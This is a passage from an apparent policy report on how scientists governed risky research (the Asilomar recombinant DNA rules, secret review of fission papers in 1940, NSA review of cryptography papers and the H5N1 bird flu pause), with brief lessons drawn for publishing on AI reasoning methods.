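| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Putting DNA from a cold-blooded animal into the safest available bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure lower than outside, weakened bacteria and plasmids | Putting DNA from a mammal or an animal virus into bacteria |
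| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms | Making a highly virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics |

The weakened organisms were the meeting's main technical idea. Air pressure and gloves fail when someone makes a mistake, but a bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory is much less dangerous if it escapes. Researchers could, for example, make a strain that depends on nutrients scarce in nature or dies in sunlight. Participants planned such strains in their spare time and agreed to share them freely. A biologist could now work towards permission for a riskier experiment by building or obtaining a safer organism.

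Participants kept some experiments on hold, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. They allowed most of the other experiments on the 1974 list, but only with specific precautions. Experiments with animal viruses, for example, could go ahead in moderate-risk laboratories if they used weakened organisms.

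The summary statement left enforcement mostly to national authorities. The organisers had drafted a section on enforcement but omitted it from the final version because participants had not discussed it and it mainly concerned American institutions. Instead, they attached an outline of a monitoring system to their report to the Academy.

### How the NIH turned the agreement into rules

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met within a day of the conference ending. It adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research, which ended the purely voluntary phase. On 23 June 1976 the NIH issued its own guidelines, which applied immediately to its laboratories, grantees and contractors. In an official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, the NIH acknowledged that its guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

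The guidelines gave every permitted experiment two grades. The first set the physical precautions, from P1, an ordinary microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. The second set how weakened the organisms had to be. For *E. coli* the levels were EK1, the standard laboratory strain; EK2, a strain that laboratory tests had shown to be very unlikely to survive outside the laboratory; and EK3, a strain that had also passed tests in animals. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that each kind of barrier was a backup for the other. The NIH director had to certify every EK2 and EK3 system, and by January 1977 had certified only three at EK2 and none at EK3.

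The guidelines also recommended that researchers describe their containment measures in their papers. Sahoo and colleagues want a similar publication norm for reasoning research.

Under these rules, the scientist in charge of a project had to supervise its safety and report problems. A biosafety committee at each university oversaw local work, and the national committee advised the NIH on the rules and on which organisms to certify. The NIH backed this oversight with its power over grants. The guidelines initially bound only research that the NIH supported, but according to Congressional Research Service (1982), the government brought together every federal agency that funded, performed or regulated such work, and the other agencies adopted the guidelines too.

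Companies using their own money remained outside this system. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Some cities and states passed their own laws. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In early 1977 the city accepted the board's advice to allow the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

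Elsewhere, companies largely complied by choice. From 1980 the NIH let them register experiments and have organisms certified, and promised to protect their trade secrets. Talbot reports that many submitted their work for approval. Cook-Deegan attributes compliance in the field first to concern about the hazards, and then to an understanding that a breach could damage public trust and threaten the research. The bills in Congress made that threat concrete, and the NIH director used them to remind scientists that the alternative to his committee could be worse.

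### What happened when researchers broke the rules

The best-documented breach took place at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), during a race to clone the insulin gene. In January 1977 the national committee provisionally approved pBR322, a plasmid easier to use than its predecessors, but researchers still had to wait for the NIH director to certify it. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months, heard about the approval secondhand, by telephone. He began using the plasmid, apparently without knowing that approval and certification were different.

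His group learned on 4 February that the plasmid was not certified, but until early March it kept growing and examining the bacteria it had made. After one of the laboratory's heads spoke informally with an NIH official, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. He repeated the work with another plasmid, which the NIH certified in April, and the university announced the result in May without mentioning the breach. The NIH certified pBR322 itself in July, after tests showed that it was safer than the plasmid Ullrich had replaced it with.

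The NIH office in charge of the guidelines apparently heard about the breach only in September, when a reporter from *Science* called. The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action. But in 1995, a federal judge in a patent dispute between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly found that the breach had become deliberate. He concluded that the researchers had kept DNA from the uncertified plasmid and used data from it in their paper and patent application. He also found that they had acted out of commercial interest, noting that one of the laboratory's heads contacted Lilly a week after the group confirmed it had the gene. The judge ruled the patent unenforceable, but an appeals court later reversed that part of his decision.

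The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that a rival group at Harvard was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. Defecting gave a group a scientific and commercial lead over those that waited.

Two other cases tested the system. Harvard's Charles Thomas, an open critic of the rules, had no formal agreement on file with the NIH. The NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months during an investigation, which found that he had followed the guidelines. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad after telling them and his collaborators that he would not. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to new applications. He had broken the DNA guidelines, but his breach of the rules protecting patients was more serious.

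The NIH could impose serious penalties, but it depended on other people to alert it to violations. Inspections uncovered none of these cases. The authorities learned of Cline's experiments through rumours among scientists, and of Thomas's missing paperwork after an environmental group requested government records.

### Why the rules became looser

The NIH had set containment high and planned to lower it as evidence came in. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserted DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The December 1978 revision of the guidelines lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted the least risky altogether. It also created a procedure for anyone to propose changes, and the NIH then amended them about every three months.

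As the rules loosened, more non-biologists gained a say in them. The national committee began with 14 scientists. The 1978 revision expanded it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about matters such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local committee had to include two people from outside its institution.

By 1983, Talbot writes, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated hazard. The rules could therefore be loosened as evidence of safety accumulated. The case does not show whether the same system would have contained a dangerous organism, or whether scientists would have accepted tighter rules as readily as looser ones.

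### Criticisms and replies

Critics have long objected that the scientists reduced a broad public question to a technical one. Mertz, for example, had taken a course on how governments and doctors might misuse genetic engineering and was uneasy about developing it at all, but the main question at Asilomar was whether bacteria might escape. Yi records complaints that the meeting excluded people the technology might affect and neglected the influence of business. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique with Berg's knowledge. The university argued that a patent would help it control safety, but Yi finds little evidence that it did.

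The organisers also left out biological weapons. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, many people thought the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had largely settled the matter. It later emerged that some states had defied the treaty. Containment would not have helped much against a government that wanted to release a pathogen.

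A defender of Asilomar can reply that its narrow question could be answered. Researchers could test whether a strain survived outside the laboratory and relax the rules if it did not. Cook-Deegan contrasts this with American restrictions on fetal research, where the dispute was moral and no experiment could resolve it. Congress and successive administrations fought over those restrictions for more than twenty years. On this view, Asilomar's narrow focus helped the pause end, though it did not answer the questions the meeting left out.

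Another charge is that scientists regulated themselves to prevent others from regulating them. *Trust in Science* lends this some support by quoting Berg's later recollection that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Scientists also lobbied hard against the bills in Congress, but not all of them opposed legislation. In March 1977 Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, wrote that federal legislation should extend the guidelines to all American work, whoever funded it.

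Cook-Deegan thinks rigid legislation would have been a serious mistake because the research proved so harmless and useful. *Pathogen Security* also credits the guidelines with being easy to update and with spreading beyond federally funded institutions. These arguments are persuasive for recombinant DNA, where the fears turned out to be exaggerated, but they are weaker as a general case for self-governance, because a law's rigidity would be less of a drawback if the danger were real.

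Some of the people who had called for the pause later regretted the episode. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, called the moratorium a silly emotional response, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. In a 1977 letter to a senator, which the magazine also quotes, Berg described the exercise in public policy as "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues. By then the debate in Congress left him little time for research.

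### The 2025 anniversary meeting

In February 2025 more than 300 people returned to Asilomar for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". This time the organisers put weapons on the programme, along with artificial intelligence and the release of engineered organisms into the environment. Critics again questioned who had a voice. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement in which civil society groups and academics challenged the meeting's democratic legitimacy and argued that scientists must not regulate themselves. A participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter was one of the few Africans there.

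After the meeting, participants published 27 separate appeals, which they called entreaties, rather than a joint statement like the one in 1975. They drafted the entreaties over the next three months and published those that at least a tenth of the attendees endorsed, so a proposal could be published without majority support. One entreaty condemns biological weapons, and another sets out ways to assess the risks of releasing engineered organisms.

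The entreaty on artificial intelligence suggests grading access to biological data and models by risk, much as the 1976 guidelines graded laboratories, but says this would not be enough without other safeguards. Participants discussed the recent example of Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates genetic sequences. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but within a month of its publication, a user had added such data back and posted the resulting model online.

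## How physicists and cryptographers reviewed papers before publication

Researchers who fear the results of their work can continue their experiments but control what they publish. American physicists did this in 1940, when they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. They kept nearly all sensitive work on nuclear fission out of the journals before their government required it. In 1981 a group that included American cryptographers proposed a similar voluntary review of papers, but many in the field distrusted the reviewer, and the review had almost no effect on what cryptographers published.

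### Szilard's request and Joliot's refusal

In December 1938 scientists in Germany found that neutrons could split the nuclei of uranium atoms, a process called fission that releases energy. If each split also released more neutrons, these might split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, began worrying about chain reactions in 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened after the discovery of fission.

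In New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down a possibility he considered unlikely, while Szilard wanted to assume the worst and take precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that physicists might need to withhold results about neutrons. He added that he would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own fission experiments, but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

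Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia University had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and soon afterwards asked the journal to hold them. Fermi disliked this but accepted the majority's view. When he learned of the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial number of neutrons released by each fission. He also argued that Joliot would eventually have to cooperate, because the Americans could read his results while withholding their own. If Szilard was right, a group that held back alone still put pressure on those who kept publishing.

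At the end of March, Szilard's circle cabled Paris a definite plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, the journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the leading Danish physicist, agreed, though he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that physicists could keep important results from military experts.

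Joliot refused. His group replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported neutron work by the Washington group. Szilard explained that this work concerned a different, harmless effect, but Joliot answered that he would publish anyway.

Joliot's group had other reasons. He believed in open science, and the French feared that if others published first, they would lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. Even if everyone kept to the pact, copies of papers passing between four countries would probably reach Germany.

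The French estimate of the number of neutrons appeared in *Nature* on 22 April 1939. It was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson warned the British government, and German scientists wrote to their education ministry and War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. By then the Columbia group had given up withholding its own papers and asked for them to be published too.

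### The reference committee of 1940

Journals around the world had published almost a hundred articles on fission by October 1939, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*. After war began in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while Americans, whose country was still neutral, continued.

Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to do something about secrecy. The only response came in April 1940, when an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard was already delaying publication of his own work. In February, he had sent the *Physical Review* a paper (Szilard 1940) and asked its editor, John Tate, to have the printers wait for a telegram before publishing it. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

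Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile measured that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite, a form of carbon, might make a reactor possible. When Szilard suggested withholding the measurement, Fermi lost his temper. He agreed to keep it secret only after George Pegram, the group's administrative head, asked him to.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these separate favours into a system. In spring 1940 he persuaded the National Research Council to set up a committee on publications. He led its subcommittee on uranium and wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the official history of the bomb project, an editor who had doubts about a paper sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to the other members and then told the editor what they had decided. They let harmless papers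 through and withheld others entirely, whereas American advisers later proposed removing only the dangerous details from papers on bird flu.

The reviewers were working scientists whom Breit trusted without official clearance. In *Gregory Breit* (1975), an American Institute of Physics interview with Weart, Breit recalled that some colleagues had been sceptical. He had described his subcommittee's subject as isotopes (variants of an element) to avoid mentioning uranium. He also left Szilard off his list of advisers because of prejudice against Szilard.

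Events soon weakened the opposition. In June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had not noticed that their result was relevant to fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Germany was defeating France that same month. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

Weart writes that Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research within a few weeks. The wider committee had within a year secured the cooperation of 237 journals in every field related to defence. In his official history, published just after the victory, Smyth congratulates the country's scientists on their "complete cooperation" with a purely voluntary arrangement. He had reason to be generous, but Weart's independent account also describes an effective system.

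The physicists had a practical advantage because nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office. AI reasoning researchers can post their papers online without an editor's approval.

### How authors kept credit

Secrecy hurt young physicists most, because they had not yet made their names. Szilard told the government's uranium committee that they deserved compensation, perhaps an addition to their salaries from a special fund. The committee did nothing, but physicists could still protect their claim to a discovery by sending a paper to a journal, which established the date even if the journal didn't print it. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Meanwhile, a limited number of colleagues could read them.

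Physicists largely kept this promise. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes letters from March and April 1946 in which Tate discussed releasing 18 withheld papers with two senior physicists. Two of the papers reported the discovery of plutonium. Glenn Seaborg, Edwin McMillan and colleagues had submitted them in early 1941, and they were published in April 1946. In 1951 Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery. The arrangement protected their claim for five years, but it would have done little for a less famous author who needed a job in 1942.

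### Did the secrecy slow Germany down?

German physicists tested graphite in January 1941, concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Weart argued that the unpublished American measurement of graphite's neutron absorption could have led them to a different approach, and that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

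Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this account after studying the German reports. They found that the graphite German industry could supply really was too impure. Germany also had too little raw material to make a better grade, and it needed what it had for steel. By February 1942 the German army knew that impurities had affected the test, but it judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce. An American paper might have encouraged German physicists to look for better graphite, but they would still have needed a way to obtain it.

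Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* that German scientists never understood how an atomic bomb would work, and that Germany never began a programme to build one. They disagree with Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, about how hard the scientists tried, but they and Walker agree that the Nazi state never made the huge industrial effort a bomb required.

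Historians have therefore established that the Americans withheld the graphite figure and that Germany gave up on graphite. The claim that the secrecy caused Germany's decision is conjecture, and the newer evidence counts against it. The secrecy may also have held back friendly scientists. Joliot's colleagues were still committed to heavy water when they fled to England in 1940, and the British adopted their approach. Weart thinks the American measurement could have changed their direction too.

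### What the silence told Soviet physicists

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short anniversary profile, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research.

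Flerov was right, and he was unusually well placed to notice because in 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium can split without being struck by a neutron, a result that other physicists might have been expected to follow up. According to the Soviet writer Igor Golovin, the lack of any American response to this discovery helped to convince the Soviets that a bomb project existed. This account is third-hand. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books quotes it from a book by the American physicist Herbert York, who was recording Golovin's views.

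It is much less certain that Flerov's inference changed Soviet policy. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen the letter. Spies provided more direct evidence. In the museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian explains that a British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941. The Soviet government did not act on it at first, partly because its security chief suspected a trap. After receiving further intelligence about German work, Stalin ordered a small project on 28 September 1942. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* also attributes the Kremlin's growing interest to intelligence reports.

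The press also reported on the secrecy itself. Time covered the National Academy's announcement of "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications and explained its purpose. In 1942 Time's *Science Hush Hushed* reported that technical journals had shrunk by as much as half and that nearly three in four physicists were doing military work. Breit's committee therefore caused only part of the drop in publication. According to Smyth, war work absorbed so many physicists that the committee eventually had almost no papers to review.

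An expert can infer from a gap in the literature that a subject has become important, but cannot learn the withheld results from it. The gap is easiest to notice when a field has published freely and then stops. In AI research, if a lab that regularly publishes its reasoning methods suddenly stops publishing on one of them, its rivals may guess that the method works. They would learn less from a missing paper if the lab rarely published.

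### The cryptographers' dispute with the National Security Agency

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping messages secret and checking that they are genuine. In the 1970s American university researchers began to publish powerful new methods. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) lists the concerns this raised for the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects American ones. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the agency could not easily break, or discover that their existing codes were weak. They might also learn something that helped them attack American codes, some of which ran on equipment dating from soon after the Second World War.

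In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, about a symposium at which researchers planned to present several of these methods. He warned that the talks might expose the speakers and the society to prosecution under arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The society held the symposium anyway, and the government took no action. Faculty advisers presented some students' papers for them so that their universities would provide legal support. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

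Researchers also received official orders. In 1978 the US Patent Office forbade George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to disclose the principles of an encryption device he had invented. The penalty for disclosure was a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office did not justify the order, say when it would end or tell him how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order about an inexpensive voice scrambler. After widely reported protests, the government lifted both orders within the year.

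Research funding also caused conflict. In 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American university research, that openly publishing work proposed by the prominent cryptographers Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest could seriously harm national security. The NSF funded Adleman but required him to submit any results that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the wording and negotiated a different version. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA, but it sent them to other experts for comment at the same time.

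### The voluntary review of 1981

The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They first considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because they had seen no secret evidence and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed, and partly because they thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

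Under their proposal, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would return each manuscript promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change or delay it requested. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal would have to comply, even after an appeal.

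Davida, the only member to dissent, opposed any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for government control. His fear drew on his own experience with the Patent Office.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the scheme and raised security concerns about two. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how they resolved those two cases. The NSA may have raised so few concerns because most of the research was harmless, or because authors held back their most sensitive papers. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Because journals and the agency received manuscripts at the same time, a dangerous result could circulate among referees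 while the NSA was still reading it.

Wallerstein's count stops in 1982, and it is unclear when authors stopped sending papers. Conflict continued after the scheme's first years over review clauses in research grants and the NSA's vetting of papers for open meetings, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). By April 1993 the White House was promoting another voluntary programme, which the computing society ACM (1994) describes. Unlike the 1981 scheme for reviewing papers, it dealt with the encryption people used, and it aimed to secure telephone calls while meeting the needs of law enforcement.

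### Why physicists trusted their reviewers more

Size does not explain the difference, because American cryptography should have been easy to organise. At the time it had only a few dozen researchers, who mostly worked together and published fewer than 100 papers a year.

The physicists had a common enemy and reviewed one another's work. Breit's committee had little to gain from suppressing a paper except keeping it from Germany. The NSA had its own interest in suppressing papers, because weak public encryption makes messages easier to read. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* summarises an investigation into allegations that the agency had interfered improperly in a national encryption standard. A cryptographer whom the NSA asked to withhold a paper could not easily tell whether publishing it would endanger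 the country or only make the agency's work harder.

Cryptographers could also argue that publishing made the country safer, because businesses increasingly sent valuable information electronically and needed strong encryption to protect it. A 1981 study from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, criticised the assumption that civilian cryptography and national security necessarily conflicted. Fission research had peaceful uses too, but by June 1940 few American physicists thought those uses were worth the risk of helping Germany.

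Wallerstein thought the cryptographers' scheme would be hard to copy, partly because few other fields had a government agency that understood the research well enough to judge it. In AI reasoning, the frontier labs have much of that expertise. They could probably judge what a new training method might do, but they would be reviewing rivals' papers and would want to use the methods themselves.

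## How the bird flu pause became government policy

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop making bird flu viruses that spread more easily between mammals. They planned to pause for 60 days but stopped for a year, then resumed without persuading their critics that the work was worth the risk. By then the US government had begun to decide which of these experiments it would pay for. Under the main review system it set up, officials examined only four projects between 2017 and 2024. In July 2026 the government banned federal funding for a much wider range of research.

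### Two papers and three votes

H5N1 is a strain of influenza that kills large numbers of birds. People occasionally catch it, mostly from infected poultry, but it does not spread easily between people. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports 577 laboratory-confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The virologist Peter Palese thought these figures exaggerated the death rate because they included only severe cases. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm and a co-author replied that blood surveys supported a rate between 30% and 80%.

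In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble those of humans. The NIH had funded both groups. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the groups were looking for genetic markers that health authorities could monitor in wild viruses. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September, before any journal had published it.

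Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The editors sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes a board with 15 non-voting federal agencies and 25 voting members, whose expertise ranged from microbiology to law enforcement and scientific publishing. The board could recommend changes but not order them.

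In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's members worried mainly about deliberate misuse and less about accidents in laboratories that copied the work. The journals were willing to leave out the details if responsible scientists who needed them could still get them.

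In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to do the same with Fouchier's (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Both papers appeared later that year.

The NSABB was trying to keep a method secret after Fouchier had announced that it worked, whereas the physicists who reviewed fission papers in 1940 had mostly dealt with findings that were still secret.

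### The researchers' own pause

The researchers announced their pause on 20 January 2012, between the board's two meetings. They agreed not to do any research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, or any experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Their letter did not mention delaying the two papers. Fouchier, Kawaoka and Adolfo García-Sastre of Mount Sinai initiated the letter, and Palese was among those who signed it.

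The NSABB's chair, Paul Keim, had also promoted the idea of a pause, which drew partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). Unlike the biologists of 1974, who had raised the alarm themselves, the influenza researchers were answering critics of experiments they had already done. They assured the public that the work had been safe and attributed the controversy partly to a "perceived fear" that the viruses might escape. Fouchier said it was "a pity that it has come to this" and acknowledged that he and his colleagues worried governments might stop the research.

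The NIH said that it and the other US agencies that conducted or funded such research would also observe the pause. An American laboratory that wanted to break the pause would therefore have needed other funding.

Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had funded both studies, said that researchers did not want an open-ended moratorium and that 60 days was a reasonable start. Osterholm, who sat on the NSABB, welcomed the pause but doubted that anyone could agree on an international plan in that time. When the 60 days ended, there was still no such plan. Canada's public health agency had decided that H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between people required the highest level of laboratory containment, while Dutch advisers still accepted a lower level for Fouchier's work. The United States was still drafting its funding rules.

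In October 2012 the three researchers who had started the pause published *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*. They argued that some countries had met the conditions for resuming the research and that others were close. In December the NIH discussed its draft rules with influenza researchers from several countries. The 39 signatories and one more colleague declared the pause over in January 2013, a month before the American rules took effect.

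The original letter asked for time to discuss the work but did not specify what had to be settled before the work resumed. The scientists waiting to restart their experiments decided for themselves that there had been enough discussion.

### Whether the experiments were worth the risk

The signatories argued mainly that a virus able to spread between mammals might emerge in nature anyway. Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* quotes their conclusion that "the benefits of this research outweigh the risks". If scientists know which mutations matter, they can look for them in samples from birds and perhaps prepare vaccines earlier. Supporters also argue that some of this knowledge cannot be obtained any other way, and that the benefits of basic research are hard to predict.

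Critics reply that developers make vaccines against viruses found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a lab-made strain will ever appear in nature. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, worries that the research itself could cause a pandemic. He and his co-authors did not reject all such work. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, they credited a later US policy with setting concrete rules on whether and under what conditions scientists could do it.

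The evidence on the research's benefits remains disputed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed eight experts for *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of them thought the advances were only incremental. The eight experts split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. The GAO chose them partly for their range of views, so the split does not show what scientists in general think.

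The experts agreed more about the risks. Seven of the eight accepted that the research could endanger safety or security. None of the literature the GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from it. One expert believed that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt", but its origin is still unresolved.

A clean record is weak evidence about rare accidents. Suppose laboratories had done this work for a combined 100 years without an escape. Even if each laboratory had a 3% chance of an escape every year, a record that good would occur about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048. A 3% annual chance might be tolerable for a harmless bacterium, but not for a virus that could start a pandemic.

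Influenza researchers also could not settle the matter by experiment, as recombinant DNA researchers largely had, because they had no safe way to test whether a virus that spread between ferrets would spread between people.

### From voluntary pause to funding pause

The US government issued its first general policy in March 2012. It required closer scrutiny of federally funded projects that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and were likely to have any of seven effects, such as making the pathogen or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. The policy would have covered the ferret experiments. Epstein objects that it applied the same standard to research that might start a pandemic as to research with much smaller possible consequences.

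In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, added a stricter procedure for experiments likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Officials above the NIH had to approve these projects before the NIH could fund them. They had to conclude, among other things, that the question mattered greatly to public health, that no safer method could answer it, and that the resulting virus could also evolve naturally.

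Epstein considers the last condition the most important. A virus that would never arise in nature could threaten people only by escaping from the research programme or being stolen from it. Studying it would create a danger without helping anyone prepare for a natural outbreak.

In 2014, accidents at the government's leading laboratories revived the dispute. Staff shipped live anthrax bacteria that were supposed to be dead, found old vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. None of the accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they showed that even the best-equipped laboratories made serious mistakes. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged colleagues to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits objectively. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier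 and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do the work safely and that the risks and benefits were hard to measure accurately.

On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for projects likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. Agencies could make exceptions for research urgently needed for public health or national security. The government said the pause would last until it had adopted a new policy after broad deliberation.

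That took more than three years and involved two symposia, a contractor's analysis of risks and benefits, and new recommendations from the NSABB. HHS lifted the pause for its own research in December 2017, when it adopted a review framework called P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"). According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), HHS appeared to be the only department to have created such a process. The other departments remained under the funding pause.

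### How the review board worked

P3CO applied to any project that could be "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that was now likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people.

NIH peer reviewers first judged a project's scientific merit. The NIH institute that wanted to fund the project then decided whether it met the definition and, if so, referred it to a review group at HHS. The institute needed the group's approval to fund the project, but could still decline after receiving it.

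ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the official list, contains four projects:

- Two projects on the spread of bird flu viruses, which NIH peer reviewers had approved in 2013 and the 2014 pause had partly frozen. The institute referred them in 2018. The group approved them with changes, and the institute released the money in 2019.
- A project referred in 2019, only part of which involved enhanced pathogens. The group rejected that part, and the NIH funded the rest.
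- A project referred in 2024 that consisted mainly of work on enhanced pathogens. The group rejected that work, and the institute funded none of the project.

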